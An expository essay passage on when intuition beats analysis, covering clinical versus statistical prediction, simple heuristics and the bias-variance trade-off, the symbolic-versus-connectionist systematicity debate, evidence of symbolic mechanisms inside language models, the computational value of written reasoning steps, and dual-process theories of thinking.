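Experience can also make an intuition worse. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if people get accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. One of his examples is a physician in the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

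Less dramatic cases are probably more common. An employer sees how the people they hired turn out but not how the people they rejected would have done. If most of the hires do well, the employer will become more confident in their eye for talent, even if the rejected candidates would have done just as well. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, makes the general point that taking one action can prevent people from learning what would have happened if they had taken another.

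Hogarth also asks when deliberate analysis would do better than intuition, and uses a supermarket bill as an example. A shopper who usually pays $100 and sees that the trolley is a tenth fuller than normal will intuitively expect to pay about $110. Adding up the prices gives the exact total, unless someone misplaces a decimal point and gets $2,376.53. Intuitive judgements tend to be a little off, and may be biased in one direction, whereas analysis tends to be either right or very wrong. Analysis is more likely to go wrong when it has more steps or when it is harder to know which method to apply.

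He sets the bias of intuition against the difficulty of the analysis and predicts which will be more accurate:

| Bias in the intuitive answer | Easy analysis | Moderate analysis | Hard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | analysis | analysis | unclear |
| medium | analysis | little difference | intuition |
| small or none | no difference | intuition | intuition |

The two equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion belong at the top left, because the eye badly misjudges them but anybody can measure them with a ruler. A complicated investment in an unfamiliar business belongs at the top right, where both the investor's hunch and their spreadsheet are likely to mislead them. Hogarth says that nobody had tested the scheme as a whole. The scheme is also for people doing their own analysis. A formula worked out by somebody else and applied by a clerk or computer removes much of the difficulty that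 favours intuition in the right-hand column.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas of this kind since the 1950s. Grove and Meehl define the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person looks over the information and forms a judgement, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure combines the information. Paul Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 comparisons of predictions about outcomes such as college success and reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every one, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

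The largest collection of comparisons, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and neither did better in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies, found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate.

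When clinicians and a formula do equally well, a hospital has reason to prefer the formula, which is cheaper and doesn't get tired. But matching the formula also suggests that the clinicians had learned something, and they did at least that well in 73 of the 136 studies.

Part of the clinicians' trouble was inconsistency. Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality-test profiles of patients and asked them to judge each patient psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then worked out a simple formula, using the weights on the test's 11 scales that best reproduced that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula was based only on its clinician's judgements, but it gave the same answer every time for the same profile, which people often fail to do.

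Kahneman and Klein think these studies show the weakness of human judgement only where the cues are weak, because a formula can detect a faint regularity and apply it consistently. People usually find strong cues when they get good feedback. Formulas also do better in highly predictable environments, such as automatic airport trains, where people do worse only when their attention lapses. To build a formula, people also need to know which variables matter, have a measurable outcome and many similar past cases, and expect conditions to stay the same. Geopolitical forecasting meets few of these requirements. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, note that people typically make these forecasts and algorithms help combine them.

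Intuition can still supply information for a formula. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, single out Meehl's distinction between gathering data and combining them. An interviewer's impression of a patient can go into the equation as a number. The studies show only that the interviewer shouldn't weigh the data.

### Why a cruder rule can predict better

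Gerd Gigerenzer accepts that people often ignore information, and thinks they are frequently right to do so. His best-known example is a rule he calls take-the-best. Suppose someone wants to know which of two cities is larger and knows a few facts about each, such as whether it has a team in the top football league. They consider the facts in order of validity, which is how often a fact points to the larger city when it is true of only one of the two. They stop at the first fact that is true of only one city, choose that city, and ignore the rest.

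Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, report a comparison of take-the-best with two other methods on 20 real data sets, such as the drop-out rates of Chicago high schools. Multiple regression calculates the best weight for every cue, while tallying counts the cues for each side, weighting them equally. Regression fitted the known data best but predicted new cases worst. Take-the-best predicted most accurately, although it used only 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the others. The researchers and every expert audience they asked had expected it to do slightly worse than regression. On the cities, take-the-best also predicted better than several more elaborate learning programs.

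To explain this, Gigerenzer and Brighton use a standard result from statistics. If someone learns to predict from a limited sample, their average squared error is

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the gap between the truth and what the method would predict on average over many samples. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the scatter in the outcomes themselves, which no method can predict.

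Suppose a café's true averages are 96 customers on Mondays, 98 on Tuesdays, 100 on Wednesdays, 102 on Thursdays and 104 on Fridays. Daily counts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10, so the noise variance is 10² = 100. The owner doesn't know any of this and has two weeks of records. They could take a separate average for each weekday or one average for all days.

Separate averages have no bias, but each rests on two days, so the variance is 100/2 = 50. The single average rests on ten days, so its variance is only 100/10 = 10. It is biased, because it ignores the weekday. It is out by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 customers on the five days, and the average of the squares is (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16)/5 = 8. After 50 weeks of records the variances are much smaller:

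| Method | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averages, 2 weeks | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Single average, 2 weeks | 8 | 10 | 100 | 118 |
| Separate averages, 50 weeks | 0 | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Single average, 50 weeks | 8 | 0.4 | 100 | 108.4 |

With two weeks of records, the owner predicts better by ignoring the weekday, even though the weekday matters and is easy to look up. The two methods predict equally well at ten weeks. The result also depends on the café. If the weekday averages were 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, the squared bias would be 200, and the single average would do much worse even after two weeks, with an expected squared error of 310 against 150.

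Take-the-best seems to win for a similar reason. It ignores how cues depend on each other, which is hard to estimate from few cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this by comparing it with a version that accounts for those dependencies, in two artificial environments. Take-the-best won in one and lost in the other, and in both cases nearly all of the difference came from variance. The predictions of Goldberg's clinicians also had scatter, which came from their own inconsistency rather than from small samples, and removing it improved the predictions in the same way.

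However, using all the information cautiously can beat ignoring some of it. With two weeks of records, the café owner could start from the single average and move one sixth of the way towards each weekday's own average. The total error would then be about 116.7, slightly less than if the owner ignored the weekday. But the right fraction depends on how much the weekdays really differ, which the owner doesn't know, and a simple rule avoids having to estimate the fraction.

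Another limit is that these comparisons are between explicit procedures, since take-the-best is as easy to write down as regression. They support intuition only if people's intuitions actually follow rules of this kind, as Gigerenzer believes many do. A fielder running to catch a high ball seems to adjust their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, usually without being aware of it. In *The Intelligence of Intuition*, Gigerenzer also describes a study in which experienced handball players watched a scene from a match, said at once what they would do, and then had time to look again. When they changed their minds, the new choice was usually worse.

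### Which environments are common

The two sides now agree on much. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but appears only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein agree that most everyday intuitions are sound, though their guesses differ about how common the exceptions are. Gigerenzer says that a rule is good or bad only relative to an environment. He adds that simple rules do well when outcomes are hard to predict, there are few cases per cue and the cues overlap, conditions he calls "not infrequent" in natural environments. He also thinks intuition got its bad name from experiments on students doing unfamiliar tasks.

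The evidence can't show how common each kind of environment is, because nobody chose the tasks to be typical. Grove and colleagues left out studies of weather and horse races, and most of what remained was clinical work, where feedback is often slow or absent. Half of Gigerenzer's 20 data sets came from a textbook on regression. Hogarth says researchers don't know enough about the range of choices people face to say whether deliberation should generally be preferred.

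"Intuition" can also mean either learned pattern recognition or a simple rule of thumb, and the two work best in nearly opposite conditions. A chess master's stock of patterns is a very flexible way to judge positions, and flexible methods need many examples, which is why Kahneman and Klein insist on long practice. A rule like take-the-best is rigid and has its biggest advantage when examples are scarce. A master's hunch about a move is more trustworthy if they have seen many positions and found out what happened next. A rule of thumb needs to suit the task, and a beginner using a suitable one may do better than someone with more data and a more elaborate method.

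The same person can judge well in one part of their job and badly in another. Shanteau lists nurses, physicians and auditors both among the experts who do well and among those who do badly. An auditor, for example, may be very good at judging whether customers will pay what they owe, but much worse at sensing fraud.

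## Explicit symbolic reasoning and what it adds

An auditor who suspects fraud still has to show it from the books, entry by entry, so that a colleague or a court can follow. This is possible because the books record debts in a form with fixed parts.

Suppose one entry is "Ann owes Bill". "Ann", "owes" and "Bill" are symbols. The entry has compositional structure because its meaning depends on these symbols and their order, so "Bill owes Ann" means something different. A rule lets someone write a new entry based on the form of an old one. For example, anyone who has "x owes y" may write "someone owes y", where the variables x and y can stand for anybody.

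### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Herbert Simon, who later described intuition as recognition, and Allen Newell thought that intelligence depends on machinery for handling such entries. Their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976), defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, arranged into expressions, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. "Physical" means that such systems obey the laws of physics, so engineers can build them.

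Logicians had already made proof mechanical by ignoring meaning and treating it as a game with tokens. Newell and Simon bring meaning back in through two things the machine can do:

- Designation: an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. On a bank's computer, "Ann" designates Ann's account if the program can use the word to change her balance, or to act differently when the balance is low.
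- Interpretation: the system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out, as the bank's computer does with "pay Bill £10".

Interpretation is what Achilles couldn't get by writing down more premises for the Tortoise.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to be as generally intelligent as humans. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They present this as an empirical claim that could be false, and compare it to the germ theory of disease, which helps doctors know what sort of cause to look for even though some diseases have other causes.

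Sufficiency is easier to accept, because a symbol system can carry out any computation that somebody specifies, which is enough if intelligence is some kind of computation. Necessity is harder to test, because it isn't obvious what would count as a counterexample. A neural network usually runs on an ordinary computer, which is a symbol system, but so does a weather simulation, and that doesn't show that clouds manipulate symbols. The computer's symbols stand for the network's weights, not for Ann or her debts. The hypothesis is only interesting if it is about symbols that stand for the things the system is thinking about. People have also used it to argue that intelligence needs only explicit reasoning, but that is a further claim, since a symbol system could do most of its work by recognising patterns.

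### The systematicity argument

The best-known argument that minds need symbols at this level comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Their target was connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units with weighted links and doesn't work by operating on structured expressions. The argument of Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, runs roughly as follows:

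1. Thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This isn't an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbols explain it. If the thought is made of the parts "John", "loves" and "the girl", then whoever has the thought already has all the parts of the other one.
4. Networks don't explain it. In a connectionist network a unit or a pattern of activity stands for the whole thought, and its links to others depend on what has occurred together in training. Nothing stops a network from acquiring one thought without the other.
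5. Somebody could build a network whose patterns do have such parts, and which processes them according to their arrangement. But this would be a symbol system built out of network units, just as a computer is one built out of transistors.
6. So the mind is a symbol system, and networks at best describe how the brain implements it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the claim that thought is systematic by contrasting knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other. Vocabulary is different, since it's easy to know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn are also willing to bet that animals are systematic, so that nobody will find one that can learn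 to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but can't learn the reverse.

One objection is that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's point that a machine could have compositional symbols without being able to produce the systematic variants of what it writes. It might have the symbols "John", "Mary" and "loves", but a program that only ever writes "John loves Mary". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept that such machines are possible, but note that building one requires a special restriction, such as a rule that only John can come first. Symbol systems are systematic by default, unlike networks. The argument is therefore no longer a proof, but it still gives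 a reason to prefer the symbolic theory, which needs fewer extra assumptions.

### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, then a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, attacked the claim that a network must either lack parts or merely implement a symbol system. The obvious way to represent "cats chase dogs" in a network is to use one unit for every word in every position. This takes a huge number of units and leaves "cats as subject" unrelated to "cats as object", a complaint Fodor and Pylyshyn also make. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* instead proposes giving each word a list of numbers, called a filler, and each position another list, called a role, and multiplying them.

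Let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1). Adding these gives (4, 3) whoever is chasing whom, so simple addition loses the order. Now let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role be (1, −1). Multiplying every number in a filler by every number in its role gives a small grid, known as their tensor product, and adding the grids for the two words gives the whole sentence (leaving out the verb):

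$$\text{cats chase dogs}: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{dogs chase cats}: \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now differ. We can find the subject of the first by multiplying each row by the subject role, adding the products, and halving the sum. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the subject is (1, 2), which is "cats". The same procedure with the object role gives (3, 1), which is "dogs". This works whenever no role's list is a combination of the others.

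No number in the grid stands for "cats", because every number mixes both words. A simple procedure can still recover the sentence's parts, but the grid doesn't contain them the way a written sentence contains the word "cats". *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) summarises what followed. The philosopher Tim van Gelder called this property functional compositionality and took it to be enough. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that parts that can only be recovered in this way don't explain why thought is systematic. They had a point, since Smolensky showed that a network can use tensor products but not that it must. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes ingenuity to get from a network. Researchers in the 1980s had little means of testing whether networks arrive at such a scheme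 when nobody designs it into them.

### What researchers find inside trained networks

Judged by behaviour alone, language models are fairly systematic. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks combine familiar parts about as well as people do on the tests psychologists use for people. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that didn't appear in its training data. They also list failures, such as models responding unsafely to a dangerous request because of a misspelling or a change in capital letters, and note that people aren't perfectly systematic either.

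Goodale and Mascarenhas think this misses the point. They imagine a language with four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list and behave perfectly systematically, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four. They also dispute that one prominent network behaves systematically. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a network trained on many small invented languages could combine words in new ways much as people do. In these languages, one word might mean a disc of some colour and another "repeat the last thing three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network did poorly with rules even slightly different from those in its training, and was unsystematic on many problems of the kind it had trained on.

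Looking inside a network offers a way to move beyond the argument over its behaviour. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama3-70B puzzles such as "cat pen cat, sun lip sun, fox map". The next word should be "fox", because the pattern is ABA. Other puzzles used the pattern ABB, which would make the answer "map". The researchers picked the words at random, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help, and the model got 95% right.

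Llama3-70B is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. It processes text in a fixed stack of layers, and in each layer components called attention heads move information between word positions. Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of head that seem to solve the puzzles in sequence. Heads in the early layers mark each word as an A or a B, depending on which other word it matches. Heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next, and heads in the late layers look up the word that letter stands for in the current puzzle. A program does roughly the same thing when it assigns values to variables and later reads them back.

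To test this, they took two puzzles in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other, and copied the heads' output from one into the other. The model's prediction shifted towards the answer for the other pattern, though the words hadn't changed. When they switched off the heads that mattered most, the probability the model gave to the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off the least relevant heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all were off. But the A and B marks weren't perfectly abstract, because they kept some trace of the particular word.

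*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, tests his scheme on seven language models. The researchers fitted a formula with fillers and roles to the numbers inside each model, then replaced those numbers with the formula's output. The models' behaviour hardly changed. When the researchers moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's inside a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", it behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A formula fitted only to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject also worked on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is evidence against the one-unit-per-word-and-position scheme, in which "scientist as subject" would have to be learned separately. It is weaker evidence for tensor products in particular,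 because other schemes for combining words with positions might fit as well.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the ABA and ABB puzzles to see when such mechanisms appear. After training, they changed a network's internal mark for A into its mark for B and measured how often it then gave the answer that the opposite pattern would require, which they call the flip rate. A network that has memorised examples, or relies on which words usually play which role, should have a low flip rate.

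| What they varied | Less varied training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|
| number of different examples | 200 examples: near 0% | 100,000 examples: 100% |
| vocabulary | 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 patterns: 5% | 10 patterns: 95% |
| words that only ever play one role | all of them: near 0% | none of them: 98% |

The networks with 100 words and two patterns solved new puzzles correctly despite their flip rate of 5%, so right answers don't show which mechanism produced them. In another test, some networks were trained on words that each appeared only as an A or only as a B, then tested on puzzles with the roles reversed. When every word had a fixed role, networks with 100 words could complete "dog pen dog" but not "pen dog pen". Fodor and Pylyshyn said human minds don't have this sort of gap. Networks with larger vocabularies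 passed the test.

The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as much training as a transformer to learn the puzzles. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that nothing in a network's design guarantees systematicity, but varied experience might explain it. If every child hears enough different sentences, none would end up understanding only half of a pair. Li and Webb's experiments show that this is possible, but not that it happens in children. Their small networks also developed only the marking heads, not the other two kinds that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B.

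### What writing steps down adds

A transformer can thus handle symbols without writing any down. But it has a fixed number of layers and goes through them once for each token it produces. If it has to answer immediately, it can therefore do only a fixed number of consecutive operations, however long the question is.

Imagine five cups in a row with a ball under the third, and a list of swaps: 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 1 and 4, 4 and 5. Someone with a pencil writes down where the ball is after each swap:

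- swap 1 and 3: the ball is at 1
- swap 2 and 5: still at 1
- swap 1 and 4: at 4
- swap 4 and 5: at 5

When someone tracks a ball through a series of swaps by writing its position on a new line after each one, every line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. If the swap includes the ball's position, the ball moves to the other position, and otherwise it stays. A list of a thousand swaps takes longer but isn't any harder.

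To answer at a glance by memorisation, a network would need 10²⁰ entries to cover every list of 20 swaps, because there are ten possible swaps at each step. A better method is to combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so a network could learn to combine any two. This takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million, which is much quicker than going through the list one by one. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the network's number of layers is fixed.

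Under a standard conjecture, no other trick can track five cups in a fixed number of rounds for lists of every length. Computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown that a transformer that answers at once, and whose internal numbers have limited precision, can do no more than a shallow circuit. Such a circuit has simple counting units in a fixed number of layers, and the number of units grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. An older result by David Barrington implies that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem that circuits can solve when their depth grows in the way the pairing method's does. The conjecture is that shallow circuits can't solve all of those problems, which would mean they can't track five cups. (With four cups or fewer, shallow circuits are enough.) Guhao Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under the same conjecture,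 a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can't directly work out long arithmetic expressions, but that a transformer of constant size can if it writes out the steps.

How much a transformer gains from writing out steps depends on how many it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that it gains very little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can track the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that also grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.

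The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a small fixed control reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. At each step the transformer writes down which symbol the machine has just written and where it moves next. To find out what is on the tape at the new place, it looks back through its own text for the last time the machine wrote there. A chain of thought therefore gives a network an expandable memory, since the text can grow while the weights stay the same. Fodor and Pylyshyn had concluded that networks can't have one, because adding units to a network changes the network, whereas anyone can give a Turing machine more memory by adding tape. They had also noted that people understand difficult sentences better with pencil and paper.

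Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, treats neural networks as a System 1 that must work with a System 2 component to be intelligent. If so, the component need not be a separate program, because the same network can write the steps and read them back. It needn't involve writing either, since a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running state, could track the ball in a single pass by remembering a number from one to five. The cup problem requires more consecutive steps as the list gets longer, and writing is one way to get them. Writing also adds storage that grows with the problem.

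These theorems concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. They also have little bearing on short problems, since a transformer with 100 layers could combine 2¹⁰⁰ swaps by pairing, far more than anyone will list. Yet written steps help on much smaller tasks. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report that language models choosing between gambles almost always picked the one with the highest average payout when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't, their choices were erratic and sometimes ignored the probabilities. Working out an average payout takes only a few multiplications and additions, so depth is unlikely to be the obstacle. More likely, written steps help because training often includes each small step but rarely the whole calculation.

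### Letting someone else check

A written list of steps also lets other people check the answer. If the cup-tracker's answer is wrong, a friend can go down the page and find the line where the ball moved to the wrong place. If the tracker just says "five", the friend can only redo the whole problem. The friend could also check the lines in any order, or give one line each to a thousand people, who would all finish in seconds. Because each line only needs to be checked against the one before it, even a network too shallow to find the answer at once could check a complete list of steps at once.

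Checking matters more as the list gets longer. Someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently, has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without a slip. And because rules depend only on the form of what is written, the checker doesn't have to understand the subject, which is why a computer program can check a mathematical proof that few people could follow. (The check shows whether the conclusion follows from the steps, not whether the writer actually reached it that way.)

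People check arguments less reliably than programs do, partly because they care about the conclusion. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more likely to judge an argument valid when they agreed with its conclusion, and others in which language models showed the same bias. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so "all birds can fly, penguins are birds, therefore penguins can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is false.

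Rules of this kind preserve truth, but they can't establish that the starting statement is true. Suppose the ball was really under the second cup and the tracker wrote down the third. Every later line can follow correctly and pass every check, but the tracker will still put the ball at 5 when it is at 4. To find the mistake, someone has to have seen where the ball went at the start.

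## One mode of thinking, two or many

Someone who works through a problem on paper can go back and check earlier steps, but people often act on the first answer that comes to mind without checking it. A well-known example is a problem that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The bat's price is a dollar higher than the ball's, and the problem is to find the price of the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x cents, the bat costs x + 100, and together they cost 2x + 100. Since the total is 110 cents, the ball costs 5 cents.

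According to dual-process theory, intuition supplies 10 cents, finding 5 cents takes deliberate work, and people avoid mental work when they already have an answer that feels right. In the serial version of the theory, held by Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich, deliberation starts only after intuition has answered, so someone who answers 10 cents may never have begun the algebra. In Sloman's parallel version, both start together, so this person began the algebra but went with the hunch. The psychologist Wim De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, objects that a parallel mind would waste effort deliberating about whether 9 is more than 1. Intuition would also no longer be fast if it had to wait for deliberation to finish in case the two disagreed.

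### Defining features and typical ones

In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich defend a narrower version of the theory. They write about Type 1 and Type 2 processing rather than System 1 and System 2, names that suggest two places in the brain. They treat only a few of the usually listed features as defining the types, and the rest as merely typical.

| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (deliberate) |
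|---|---|---|
| Defining | runs by itself once something triggers it | can keep a supposition apart from what the person believes |
| Defining | doesn't need working memory | needs working memory |
| Typical | fast | slow |
| Typical | many things at once | one thing at a time |
| Typical | unconscious | conscious |
| Typical | associative | rule-based |
| Typical | biased answers | correct answers |
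| Typical | unrelated to intelligence | better in more intelligent people |

Working memory is the small store that holds what someone is currently thinking about. When someone multiplies 17 × 24, for example, it holds the 340 from 17 × 20 while they work out 17 × 4. Stanovich uses the term "cognitive decoupling" for the ability to keep suppositions apart from beliefs. People use this ability when they test the answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem by asking what the total would be if it were right.

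Each mode's typical features accompany its defining ones only under certain conditions. In reasoning experiments, for example, deliberate answers are usually correct because researchers choose problems where past experience doesn't help much and ask people to try hard. In everyday life, a practised intuition may be right, and someone who deliberates may talk themselves out of it.

This definition gives one deliberate type and many intuitive processes. Evans and Stanovich count emotional responses, unnoticed learning, skills practised until they become automatic, and perhaps some innate special-purpose mechanisms as intuitive. None of these needs working memory, but they may share little else, just as octopuses and ants are both invertebrates but have little else in common. Stanovich also splits the deliberate side into the capacity to carry out the steps of reasoning, which intelligence tests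 measure, and the disposition to start on them. The theory therefore has two types of thinking, or three if the deliberate side is split, or many if each intuitive process is counted separately.

### Features that don't line up

Keren and Schul (2009) doubted that the features usually listed to distinguish two modes of thinking occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer pointed out that six two-way features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and that only two of these combinations would occur if the features always went together. Evans and Stanovich replied that they knew of no theorist who claimed this and that no theory in psychology could meet such a standard. Still, inferring one feature from another requires those two combinations to be much more common than the other 62.

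Some processes combine features of intuition and explicit reasoning. Understanding a sentence is fast and unconscious but, on the usual account, rule-based. Sorensen (2016), in *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, discusses another example, from the philosopher Richard Samuels. People judge the size of a number from its digits in about a fifth of a second, and they can't help doing it. Asked which of two digits is printed in bigger type, they hesitate over a large 2 next to a small 9. This judgment has most of the features of intuition, but Arabic numerals are far too recent to have their own evolutionarily old mechanism. Sorensen accepts that a few such cases are not a serious problem for the division into two types, since a theorist can drop one feature from the list. But if almost every feature had such exceptions, the division would explain nothing. He prefers a single scale on which processes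 vary by degree.

The psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue in *The Insidious Number Two* that nobody has ever shown that four features of mental processes go together: whether they are conscious, intentional, efficient and controllable. Five defenders of dual-process theory, including De Neys, Evans and Stanovich, answered that this criticism is out of date because such a theory needs only one dividing feature. Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a feature that isn't linked to any others predicts nothing. They also quoted the defenders' papers, several of which still describe intuition as fast and undemanding, and one of which adds that it is unconscious.

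The reply is fair to what the five defenders wrote, but Evans and Stanovich's version does make predictions that could fail. One concerns a problem with four cards, which show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with an A has a 3 on its back. To test the rule, someone must turn over the A and the 7, since a 7 with an A behind it would break the rule. Only about 10% of people get this right, and most choose A alone or A and 3, the symbols that the rule mentions. Evans and Stanovich predict that intelligence will help with this abstract version, which takes working memory, but will hardly matter when the cards describe a familiar situation in which people can see the answer. Studies have found this pattern.

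The other main evidence for two processes comes from arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Suppose nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. It doesn't follow that some addictive things aren't cigarettes, but 71% of people in experiments by Evans and colleagues accepted that conclusion. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form that concluded that some millionaires aren't rich. For a valid form of argument, the figures were 89% with a believable conclusion and 56% with an unbelievable one. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer think these results show only a conflict between two rules, and Evans and Stanovich concede that a conflict alone shows two influences, not two processes. But they point out that when people must answer quickly or remember something else at the same time, logic influences them less and belief influences them more. If these conditions only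 made the task harder, people would guess, and both influences would shrink.

This shows that logical reasoning depends on time and memory more than belief does. A single process could also explain the result if it took in the meaning of the conclusion before the form of the argument, because interrupting it would have the same effect. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, remarks that their serial model looks much like the single-process model they reject.

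### Whether the deliberate answer takes deliberation

De Neys disputes an assumption that serial and parallel theorists share, which he calls exclusivity. It holds that when a problem pits a tempting wrong answer against the right one, intuition cannot produce the right one. If so, people who answer 5 cents to the bat-and-ball problem must have first thought of 10 cents, or of no answer, and then worked out the right one.

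The two-response design tests whether people need to deliberate to reach the right answer. Participants first give whatever answer comes to mind, usually against a deadline, while memorising something unrelated, or both, to limit deliberation. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like. De Neys reports that people who are right the second time were usually right the first time too. People rarely change a wrong answer to the right one. Studies of moral dilemmas found the same pattern. People who would sacrifice one life to save five, a choice thought to require deliberation, usually chose this in their first response.

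De Neys also cites *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020), which collected 23,292 observations from 1,706 participants on classic problems, including the one about Linda the bank teller. He reports that limits on deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. The figure is suggestive but may overstate the accuracy of intuition alone. The study prompted people to think fast without setting a time limit, so some may have deliberated anyway, and problems with two or three possible answers let some people be right by luck.

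People who get a problem wrong often seem to sense that something is off. *When fast is right and slow is wrong* (Beucler and De Neys, 2026) uses the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Those who made this mistake were less confident than when they answered ordinary questions correctly, even when a deadline and a memory task kept them from deliberating.

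Deliberating longer helps less than one would expect. Beucler and De Neys report that telling people to stop and think brings weak gains, and that paying them, even very large sums, doesn't help much. In a meta-analysis with colleagues, they found that longer thinking mainly helped people who made few reasoning errors and did little for those who made many. Lawson and colleagues suggest that slowing down might fail because people lack the relevant knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that a combination can't be more probable than one of its parts can think longer about the Linda problem and only apply the wrong idea more carefully.

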